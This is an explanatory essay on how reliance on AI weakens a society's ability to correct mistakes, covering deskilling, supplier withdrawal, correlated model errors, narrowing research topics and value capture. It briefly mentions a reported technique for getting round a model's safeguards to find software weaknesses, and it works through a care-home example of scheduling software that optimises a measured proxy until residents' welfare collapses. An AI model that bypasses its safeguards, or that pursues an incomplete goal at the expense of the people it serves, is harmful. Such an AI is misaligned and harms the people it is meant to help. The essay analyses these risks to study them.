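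Economists disagree about how often this happens. The standard example is the QWERTY keyboard, but Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that there was little good evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was any better. The maker of a better product can also pay people to switch. In the example above, if users moved one at a time and B's maker paid each just enough to make up the difference, it would spend about 160, and the users would end up 200 better off in total. So the market could switch to B if its maker could raise the money and later recover it from users.

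An AI model probably becomes only a little more useful to each user as more people adopt it. A firm that drafts letters with a chatbot, for example, gains little when other firms use the same one. Wider adoption is more likely to add value to what people build around a model, such as staff training, procedures that regulators have already approved, and software that connects the model to company records. A country could therefore have several excellent models available and still find it very hard to replace the one its hospitals use.

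### What people lose when AI does the task

Deskilling is the loss of a human ability because a machine now does the task. Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. Software can mark possible adenomas (growths that may become cancerous) on the screen during the exam. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how doctors perform without this software after they have used it, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025).

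Researchers examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced the software and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to a review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*. The 95% confidence interval for this 6-point drop, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower.

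Each of these doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the result. But nobody assigned doctors or periods to AI at random, and there was no comparison group of centres that never introduced it. According to the review, the patients may have differed between the two periods, and the season or a longer trend may have affected the result. The researchers said that the decline appeared among most of the endoscopists and was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates, as The Hospitalist reported. They found this surprising, but chance would tend to produce the same pattern, because a centre that has an unusually good three months is likely to have a more ordinary three months afterwards.

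The study also can't show whether doctors lost an ability or were just paying less attention. Doctors who don't look as hard because the software usually does the looking might recover within days of switching it off, while those who have forgotten what a flat, pale adenoma looks like might need months of retraining. A hospital deciding whether it could do without the software would need to know which had happened.

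The review found only this study when it searched for direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. The Polish figures should not be treated as final, because *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) has since reported a prospective trial, which follows doctors over time and includes people with different levels of experience.

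People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in a randomised trial for Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two short tasks with a Python library that none of them knew. Half could use an AI assistant. Afterwards everyone took a quiz on the library without AI. The engineers who had used AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors. The engineers with AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

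Shen and Tamkin assigned the engineers at random, so their trial is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study. Anthropic also deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result about the kind of product it sells. But the trial covered only one library and a single session, with the quiz immediately afterwards, so it cannot show whether the engineers with AI would have caught up after a month of ordinary work.

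Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write the code or fix their errors mostly scored below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations scored 65% or more. That suggests AI can help people learn if they use it to understand the work. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better engineers.

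The effect on beginners may eventually matter more than the effect on experts. Even if no one forgets a skill, a profession can lose it when the people who have it retire and their replacements never learned it. If 4% of a profession retires each year and no newcomer learns to do the task unaided, the share of members who can do it falls by about a third in ten years. An employer might hardly notice in that time, because there would still be an older colleague to ask.

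### When the supplier can withdraw

A customer that has kept its skills can still depend on a supplier. Tran writes that a public service leaving its cloud provider, the company whose computers run its software, may have to rewrite its applications for a different API (the interface through which programs send each other requests), move large amounts of data, and replace the services that check users' identities and monitor for faults. If it has adapted an AI model to its own data, it may have to repeat that work and then train its staff on the new system.

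Replacing only the model is usually much easier, and sometimes takes only a few lines of code. But a careful customer would rerun the tests it ran on the old model, because the new one will make different mistakes.

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers suddenly had to make such a replacement. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for general use, on 9 June. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a less restricted version (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The government was worried about a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards to find weaknesses in software. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the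 controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 the next day.

Most users had something to fall back on. The order did not cover Anthropic's older models, and Vercel, which resells access to AI models, told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that these were still available. But Ashish Tandon, who heads the Indian software company Indusface, said in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* that teams lost access overnight with no warning and no recourse. He advised companies to treat models as interchangeable components. A consultant in UC Today's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* recommended writing a second model into the contract.

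But the suspension was a mild test, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and hardly anyone could have dismissed staff or redesigned a department around it. Most customers who returned to an older model had been using it the week before. Their experience is weak evidence of how a hospital would cope if it lost a model it had relied on for three years.

Fable 5 also came back slightly changed. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. The service sent blocked requests to an older model. Customers that had waited for Fable 5 to return therefore could not assume that their processes would work as before.

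A second American supplier would have been enough in this case, but not if the government had restricted every model of similar ability. That is one reason the suspension strengthened calls in India for domestic AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports proposals for a national fund of ₹500 billion a year, about $5 billion. A domestic supplier would protect Indian users from an American order, but it would not necessarily be easier to leave, as Tran notes. A ministry that could not leave an Indian supplier would have much the same difficulty correcting its mistakes.

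Withdrawing a model quickly is one way for governments to correct mistakes, so dependence on a model can constrain regulators as well as customers. Anthropic argued that the withdrawal of Fable 5 was unjustified because other public models could find the same weaknesses, but it agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process. If Fable 5 had been dangerous, the government could have removed it with only modest disruption because it was so new. Once hospitals and banks could not operate without a model, officials would have to weigh the danger of leaving it running against the harm of switching it off, and they might reasonably hesitate.

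Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI, had much more notice. SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other companies owned by Musk had violated contracts. It gave Cursor the longest notice their contract allowed, about eleven weeks, but said it would not provide future models, including the forthcoming Astra.

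Developers who used Cursor had no part in that contract, and the law gave them little protection. European cloud customers have been able to change providers on two months' notice since September 2025, and from January 2027 providers will not be able to charge them for switching. But the law does not protect customers whose provider stops serving them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). It is also unclear whether the law covers access to AI models.

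In the end, OpenAI did not cut them off. It extended the deadline in November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the tool Grok Build. The agreement kept OpenAI's models in the tool, added Astra, and set stronger protections on how people could use the models and their output (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*). The companies did not disclose the financial terms.

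Cursor would probably have survived the cutoff. It said OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its user traffic, and it already offered models from other companies, including xAI. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it planned to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to a news report carried by Euronext. Developers could also have paid OpenAI directly and connected their own accounts to Cursor. Cursor had these options because it offered a choice of models before the cutoff was announced, whereas a tool built around a single company's model would have had eleven weeks to create them.

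### Skills nobody misses, and exits that work

Machines have made many skills obsolete, and people have rarely regretted it. Few engineers can still use a slide rule, and this hasn't made bridges worse. A society that insisted on preserving every skill would waste much effort that it could use to learn new ones.

But calculators were unusually safe to depend on. Many companies make them, they cost very little, and no supplier or government can switch them off remotely. A calculator also gives the same answer every time, and an engineer can check that answer with a rough estimate or a second calculator. An AI model that runs on its supplier's computers has few of these advantages. The supplier can change or withdraw it, and users may need the skill it replaced to tell whether its answer is right. For example, an endoscopist who can no longer find adenomas unaided will also struggle to notice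 the ones the software misses.

Sometimes an organisation discovers that it needs a skill only after it has stopped teaching it. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s, when satellite navigation seemed to make this unnecessary. It brought the training back in the following decade, partly because an enemy can jam satellite signals. It could do this because books, instruments and experienced navigators still existed. If it had waited another 40 years, it would still have had the books, but probably very few people who had used them at sea.

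Having several AI suppliers lets a country stop using one of them if they do not all depend on the same government, cloud provider or chips. The remaining suppliers also need spare capacity. Suppose four equal suppliers serve a country and each runs at 90% of its capacity. If one fails, the other three can take on only a third of its work, and a sixth of the country's total demand goes unmet. Any one of the failed supplier's customers could switch easily, but they cannot all switch at once. Having several suppliers also does little to protect against mistakes if their models make similar ones.

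Open models offer stronger protection against withdrawal, because nobody can take back a copy that a hospital already has on its own machines. But the hospital needs suitable computers, people who can run the model, and a model that is good enough for the job. An open model may already be good enough for sorting letters. Whether one is good enough for the hardest work will depend on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones.

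The most reliable way to know that a fallback works is to use it regularly. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because heavy use of the autopilot could weaken their skills. According to The Decoder, experts responding to the Polish colonoscopy study have called for similar measures, including regular practice without AI. If the software does help doctors find more adenomas, doctors who practise on patients without it will miss some, so recorded examinations would be better for practice where they are realistic enough. For high-stakes decisions, Kasneci and Kasneci recommend an easier measure, in which staff justify each decision in their own words. This could keep them thinking about the case, but people can also learn to write a plausible justification without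 much thought.

These measures cost money every year, and in most years nobody needs them. Tran acknowledges that keeping extra staff, suppliers and fallbacks may reduce efficiency in the short term, and that organisations cannot remove every dependency. It makes sense to spend most where an interruption would quickly harm people and where the skill takes years to rebuild. A design studio that loses its image generator for a month can wait or hire an illustrator, but an emergency department that loses its AI tools has to keep treating patients, and new doctors take years to train.

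The benefits office could have kept much of its ability to go back by having caseworkers assess a random one in 20 applications by hand before seeing the system's answer. If the office received 40,000 applications a year, caseworkers would have assessed 2,000 of them. If 1% of applicants had the disability in question and the system wrongly rejected half of them, caseworkers would have disagreed with it about ten times in the first year. Someone might well have noticed the fault before other departments built anything on the system. The remaining caseworkers could not have taken over the whole workload at once, but they could have handled the most urgent cases and trained others to do the rest.

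## How using the same few AI systems makes mistakes shared

A caseworker who checks an AI system's decisions can catch only the mistakes she would not have made herself, so the benefits office needs her to assess some applications before she sees the system's answer. Societies also depend on independent judgments. If hospitals, courts and newspapers reach their conclusions in different ways, one will often get right what the others get wrong, and their disagreement gives people a reason to look again. Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar AI systems, makes such disagreement rarer.

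### Why it helps that people err differently

Suppose $N$ engineers each estimate how high a river will rise. Their estimates scatter around the truth with variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two engineers have a correlation of $r$, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average estimate is

$$s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right)$$

If each engineer's error has variance $s^2$ and the errors are unrelated, the average error of 100 engineers has variance $0.01s^2$, so the average is typically ten times as accurate as one engineer. If the correlation $r$ between their errors is 0.5, the variance is $0.505s^2$, about the same as for two engineers with unrelated errors. Hiring another thousand would hardly help, because the variance can't fall below $rs^2$.

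In *The Difference* (2007), the social scientist Scott Page explained the value of variety with his diversity prediction theorem. It states that the squared error of a group's average prediction equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their predictions. Suppose two engineers predict that the river will rise 90 cm and 120 cm, and it rises 100 cm. Their squared errors average 250 and the variance of their predictions is 225, so the group's squared error is 25 and its average prediction is wrong by 5 cm. If both engineers instead adopt an AI model's prediction of 108 cm, the group is wrong by 8 cm, even though the model is more accurate than either engineer. The theorem holds for any set of predictions, so it does not show that variety always helps. Adding a third engineer who predicted 300 cm to the original two would increase the average squared error more than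 the variance, and the group would be wrong by 70 cm.

A society can often correct a mistake when only one person has the right answer, as long as others can recognise it. In the ozone debate, the example of American aerosol makers who had already given up CFCs was more useful than any average of opinions about whether substitutes were possible.

W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication), gave a more general reason to keep several approaches available. His law of requisite variety holds that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are problems that call for different responses. A thermostat that can only turn on the heating is useless in a heatwave. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) treats requisite variety as one of four things people need to be in control, and its version of the requirement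 includes whether people would actually use the responses they have. A country with 20 possible treatments for a disease gains little from the other 19 if every doctor's AI system recommends the same one.

Keeping other approaches in use takes resources now and may never bring a benefit. In 1991, the organisation theorist James March described this problem as a balance between exploring new possibilities and exploiting what already works. Exploiting usually brings results sooner and more reliably, so organisations tend to explore too little. In March's simulation, the members of an organisation learned from its shared beliefs, while the organisation learned from members who knew better. The organisation ended up with more accurate beliefs when members learned slowly, because fast learners adopted the shared beliefs before it could learn what they knew. AI that instantly gives everyone the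 best current answer could turn a whole profession into fast learners, especially if the models also learn from their users.

### Better for each firm, worse for both

Farmers who all plant the same crop can lose everything to one pest. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can do harm even without an unexpected shock of this kind.

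Suppose two firms have one vacancy each and one applicant is outstanding. Each firm's recruiters identify her half the time, independently of the other firm's, and an algorithm identifies her 70% of the time. If both firms rely on recruiters, there is a 75% chance that one of them hires her. If both use the algorithm, the chance falls to 70%, because when it misses her, it misses her for both firms. But neither firm gains by going back to its recruiters while the other uses the algorithm. If each is equally likely to hire first, a firm that keeps the algorithm has a 35% chance of hiring her, and one that switches back has a 32.5% chance. An algorithm that identified her 80% of the time would leave both firms and the applicant better off, so the harm depends on the algorithm being good enough to adopt but not good enough to make up for the loss of a second, independent judgment.

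Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 language models rate how well real résumés fit real job descriptions. In one simulation, every firm advertised the same job and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used one model, every firm would reject the same three quarters of applicants. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so not every rejection was necessarily a mistake.

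The results were more favourable to monoculture when each firm could hire only one person and each person could take only one job. A single shared model was still the worst of the AI options for firms, because they missed more of the best applicants. But the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better, because they could choose among several firms that wanted them. A single model also left people who could not apply widely at less of a disadvantage. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled a person's chance of a job when all firms used the same model, but multiplied it by about seven when firms chose at random.

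Firms did best when they used the latest models from different companies. These models' mistakes were more alike than those of a random selection of models, but their accuracy more than made up for this. That is a real objection to keeping weaker systems in use only for variety, at least for a task like sorting résumés, where a firm that hires the wrong person can hire someone else next year.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

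A few companies supply most of the language models that businesses use. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of what companies spent on these models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. These shares change quickly. Menlo had put OpenAI's at 50% two years earlier. Three large suppliers would still provide useful variety if their models made different mistakes.

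Kim and colleagues found that different AI models often make the same mistakes. They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. For each pair of models, they looked only at questions both got wrong, because two good models will naturally agree on right answers. On the first leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%.

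Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, made more similar mistakes. But the more accurate two models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. In one odd case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them. A customer that buys from two suppliers to protect itself against mistakes may therefore get much less protection than it expects. (It would still be protected if one supplier withdrew its model.)

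These figures probably overstate how much the models share a way of thinking. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and people fall for the same ones too. If the answer key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. The study shows that models are far from independent, but it did not compare them with groups of people, so it does not show that they are less independent than, say, doctors who went to the same medical school.

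AI models have continued to share mistakes as they have improved. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed the same 160 questions in a set of more than 12,000, and sometimes all picked the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, in a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

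Shared mistakes also make a second opinion less useful, as the Colombian test shows. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority of them would be right more than 99% of the time. Shared mistakes may not explain the whole shortfall, because weak models can also lower a vote's accuracy. The paper's conclusion that the models collectively know the answers is doubtful. It rests on at least one model being right on 98.4% of the questions, but if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right about 98.7% of the time.

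Shared mistakes matter most when one AI system checks another. Developers often use a language model as a judge to grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues found that every judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrated models more accurate than itself. An institution that replaces its human reviewers with a second AI model could see its measured error rate fall while the true rate stays the same.

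### Similar answers to open questions

Many important questions have no known correct answer. A city that wants to reduce flooding could build walls, restore wetlands, move houses or change its insurance rules, and it helps if different advisers suggest different options.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models to respond 50 times to each of 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots. They converted each response into numbers that represent its meaning, then used these to score how similar two responses were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models was between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba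 gave the same nine-word answer.

These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. The original comparison was with randomly paired responses to different requests, which scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but such responses, a motto and a recipe for example, would differ whoever wrote them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8. The responses were therefore more similar than this baseline, but by much less than the original comparison suggested. Jiang and colleagues' current text describes the random pairs only as a guide to the scale.

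Models strongly favour certain ideas. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample, 80.5% of the models' metaphors for time involved a river. But people have compared time to a river for thousands of years, so the models may just be reproducing human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check this by collecting metaphors from people online, but gave up because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions. Kim and colleagues report that Wenger and Kenett (2025) did compare models with people, and found that language models' responses to creative tasks were much more similar to one another than people's were.

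### A narrower science

Shared blind spots in science might do the most harm to a society's ability to notice mistakes, because scientists find many that nobody else can see. The largest study of AI and research topics, Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model identified about 311,000 of them as using AI, and experts confirmed that its selection was mostly accurate.

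Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years sooner. Ambitious scientists may adopt AI sooner, which would explain part of the gap, but the gap persisted among scientists with similar early careers.

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues placed each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took samples of AI and non-AI papers and measured how far each sample reached from its centre. The AI samples' reach was 4.63% smaller, and the gap appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. AI research clustered in topics that already had plenty of data. A topic's earlier popularity, funding or influence explained almost none of the difference.

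Papers that built on the same AI study were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many researchers build on one popular result without engaging with each other's work. Scientists who do not read the other papers on their subject are less likely to notice when two of them contradict each other.

The 4.63% is the difference between AI papers and other papers. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so the figure does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Science would narrow if AI research replaced other research, but not if scientists did it in addition. The study cannot prove that AI caused the difference, and most of its data predate language models.

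Other studies mostly agree that AI-based research concentrates on fewer topics, but they differ on whether science as a whole has narrowed. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) reports that in most fields, the five most common topics make up a larger share of works that use AI than of other works, by about 20 percentage points. Works that used other methods showed no such gap, so the concentration is not simply due to researchers choosing problems that suit a powerful tool. But *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that the variety of topics in physics and mathematics has barely changed since 2022. In the health and life sciences, variety was already declining and has fallen faster since then. The faster decline coincides with the arrival of language models, but this is weak evidence that they caused it.

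*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which draws on 39 million papers in medicine and social science, concludes that AI-assisted research departs less from existing knowledge and is less likely to contradict it. It also finds that errors become correlated, and that higher output offsets random noise but brings less benefit as AI use grows. The variance formula predicts this, because publishing more papers raises $N$, which shrinks the random part of the error but not the shared part. The scientists in the study were also most likely to adopt an AI-generated idea when it resembled their own, so they might not pursue unusual suggestions even if a model made them.

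There is also good evidence that AI makes individual papers more original. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) scored more than a million publications for creativity, defined as novelty combined with later citations. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth, although citations are an imperfect sign of usefulness when AI is fashionable. These results need not conflict with the finding of Hao and colleagues. If 100 biologists each apply the same new image-recognition method to a different tissue, each paper pairs a method and a tissue that nobody had paired before, but the 100 papers still closely resemble one another. Similarly, Ding and colleagues found that researchers who used existing AI models as tools mostly produced new combinations of existing knowledge, while those who adapted the models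 to their own problem were more likely to introduce new concepts.

### Improving a paradigm instead of testing it

A field can be very productive within a framework that is not the best one available. Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, compares science to a walker who always goes downhill and ends up in the nearest valley, which may not be the deepest. One of his examples is geometric algebra, which William Clifford developed in 1878 as a single language for describing space. Physicists adopted a rival system that was less general but easier to teach, and after a century of textbooks that taught it, few had reason to reconsider. Critics could answer that physicists did extremely well with the system they chose, and Mabrok cannot show how much better they would have done with the other.

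He argues that AI could make it harder for a field to change frameworks, because most AI for science helps researchers work faster within existing ones. Suppose a field produces 10 useful results a year, and a rival framework would produce 15 a year after five years in which everybody learned it and produced nothing. The field would lose 50 results during those five years and make them up over the next ten. Now suppose AI doubles the output of the old framework but does nothing for the rival, because there is no data on it to train with. The old framework then produces 20 results a year against the rival's 15, so a field that switched would never make up its losses.

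The argument depends on AI helping the established framework more than its rivals. If AI doubled the output of both, a field that switched would recover its losses as quickly as before. If it also cut the time to learn the rival from five years to one, the field would recover its losses in two years. Hao and colleagues found that AI research clusters where data are plentiful, which suggests that established frameworks currently get more help. Mabrok does not measure how much AI research reinforces existing frameworks.

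He also gives reasons why AI might help scientists escape. Models learn from texts that include abandoned theories and unexplained results as well as accepted ideas, and they could match forgotten methods to current problems more thoroughly than any person could. Unlike a scientist, a model has no career to protect and has not spent ten years mastering one formalism. He suggests building AI reviewers that challenge the basic assumptions of a research proposal, and systems that translate results from one formalism into another to see which difficulties disappear.

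The weakest part of this argument is the claim that models have escaped scientists' habits. A model trained on a century of papers by scientists with careers to protect may well have learned which ideas those scientists dismissed. The models in the Colombian test settled on the same wrong answers even though they had no careers to protect.

### What shared systems make easier

When many organisations use the same system, its supplier can correct a mistake for all of them at once. If 10,000 doctors share a mistaken belief about a drug, somebody has to reach and persuade each of them, and some will retire before they change their minds. In July 2026, everyone who used Fable 5 received its new safety filter at the same time. They also received its extra false alarms, since a bad correction spreads just as fast. The evidence for this advantage, mainly everyday experience with software updates,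 is considerable, but it concerns the last step of correction. Somebody still has to notice the mistake first, which is harder when no other system gives a different answer. Mistakes in shared systems are therefore easiest to correct when they soon become obvious, as when a program crashes, and hardest when they look like ordinary results.

AI can also make unusual ideas much easier to try. A chemist who would never have spent six months on an unlikely compound may spend an afternoon simulating it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that AI directed attention towards less explored areas in particular research settings. It also describes theoretical models by the economist Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI keeps scientists on familiar ground by making work there easier, and only very capable AI leads them to explore. If Gans is right, the narrowing of research seen in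 past data could reverse as AI improves. Nobody has yet tested that prediction on the strongest recent AI models.

Developers and users can make models' answers more varied, at least on the surface. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, such as asking the model to avoid whatever most language models would write. All five increased the measured variety. With the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that could be classified. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and a language model classified the responses. Jiang and colleagues want developers to build variety into training as well, so that it does not depend on users knowing what to ask for.

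Models that word their answers differently can still make the same mistakes. One model may describe time as a river and another as a glacier, but both may be wrong about the same point of Colombian law. An institution that wants a useful second opinion should choose models whose errors differ on the kinds of cases it handles, regardless of which companies made them. Kim and colleagues point out that public leaderboards already have the data needed to measure how much models' errors overlap, and they recommend that leaderboards track it.

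Even a few people can supply much of the missing variety. Suppose ten models each have an error variance of $s^2$, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. The variance of their average is $0.91s^2$, and adding 90 more such models only reduces it to $0.901s^2$. If the institution instead averages the ten models' combined answer with the judgement of one equally accurate person whose errors are unrelated to theirs, the variance falls to about $0.48s^2$. The person has to have learned the job from something other than the models and reach a judgement before seeing what they recommend.

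## How optimising for present values can stop them changing

A society with plenty of independent judges can still leave a mistake in place if nobody minds it. What people mind depends on their values, which change with experience. Residents of a city that has built motorways for thirty years may come to wish it had built trams, and a man who worked every weekend may regret it once his children have left home. AI that gives people what they want today, or the part of it that a computer can measure, could make such changes in values slower and rarer.

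### When a measure becomes a target

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in work on monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people rely on it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". Exam results, for example, are a fair guide to how much pupils have learned as long as schools raise them mainly by teaching well. If a government starts paying schools by results, some schools will coach pupils for the exam and steer weak pupils away from it, so the results the government now relies on become a worse guide to learning.

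Pursuing one measurable good can also destroy things nobody thought to measure. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells a case from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. Eighteenth-century German foresters wanted timber, which they could count, so they planted trees at regular intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production rose, and the method became the world standard for a century. But the foresters had also removed the leaf litter, plants, insects and birds that kept the soil fertile and the trees healthy. The new forests suffered more from storms and disease, and later foresters had to bring in fertiliser, insecticide and even birds. The damage took several generations to become visible, and the people who chose the method had died by then.

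*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives mathematically when this kind of neglect becomes disastrous. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world but has limited resources, and an AI agent pursues a goal that includes only some of those attributes.

A care home makes a simple example. Suppose its staff have ten hours a day to divide between tasks that the home records, such as baths and medicines, and conversation with residents, which it doesn't. With $x$ hours of recorded tasks and $y$ hours of conversation, the residents' welfare is

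$$W = 20 - \frac{10}{x} - \frac{10}{y}$$

The home starts with two hours of recorded tasks and eight of conversation, which gives a welfare of 13.75. It then adopts scheduling software whose only goal is to increase recorded tasks. This helps at first, and welfare reaches 16 at five hours of each. But the software keeps adding recorded tasks, and welfare falls back to 13.75 at eight hours of tasks, then to 8.9 at nine hours and −81 at 9.9 hours, when only six minutes are left for conversation.

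Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for any incomplete goal to have this effect if an agent pursues it indefinitely. The care home illustrates the main ones. Time spent on recorded tasks leaves less time for conversation, and residents' welfare falls without limit as conversation runs out. If a lack of conversation could lower their welfare by at most five points, the software could do no more harm than that. According to one of the paper's conference reviews, the theorem is roughly that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some possible state of the world is arbitrarily bad.

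The NeurIPS reviewers also questioned how far the result applies to real systems. Real systems do not optimise forever, and most harms have some limit. The early improvement seems the most realistic part of the result, and it gives managers good reason to trust the software before it starts doing harm.

The paper's remedies include an agent that changes little outside its goal, and one that works slowly enough for its user to revise the goal along the way. At the care home, a manager who visited every month could notice that residents were lonely and add conversation to the agent's goal. But she would have to care about loneliness, and years of looking at task counts might make her care less.

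### When people adopt the measure as their own

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen examines how people come to want what an institution measures. Value capture begins with a person or group whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. Their surroundings offer an explicit, usually simplified version of those values, often a number, and they let it dominate their decisions without adapting it to themselves. For example, one of Nguyen's relatives went on holiday with two friends who wore step-counting Fitbits and refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

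His main example is the *US News & World Report* ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Before the rankings, law schools had different missions, such as research, corporate law or serving poor local communities, and applicants had to think about which kind of legal career they wanted. Once the rankings appeared, a school that kept an unusual mission dropped down the list and lost donations and applicants, so most schools gave theirs up. Most applicants began to care about the ranking itself.

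A dean who chased the ranking only to protect donations still knew what her school had given up, and she might have gone back to its old mission if the ranking had disappeared. But an applicant who simply wanted to attend the highest-ranked school might never notice a loss, because she had never worked out what else she wanted from a legal education. Nguyen's main objection to value capture is that people who take a value ready-made stop adjusting it in light of their own experience, which is how they would normally discover that it was wrong for them.

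Governments can be susceptible too. The United Nations committee behind the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, published it with a long report warning that the ranking was a gross simplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to rank higher, even though doing so brought no concrete reward.

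People can use a measure without being captured by it. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy might count her steps for three months, then ask whether she feels better and stop counting if she doesn't. But controlled use can be hard to distinguish from what Nguyen calls application capture, in which people describe their values as before but apply them by using the measure. A scholar might sincerely say that she cares about truth, yet judge each of her articles by how often others cite it. A survey of her values would show no change, so researchers who want to know whether AI is narrowing people's values will have to look at how people make decisions as well as what they say they care about.

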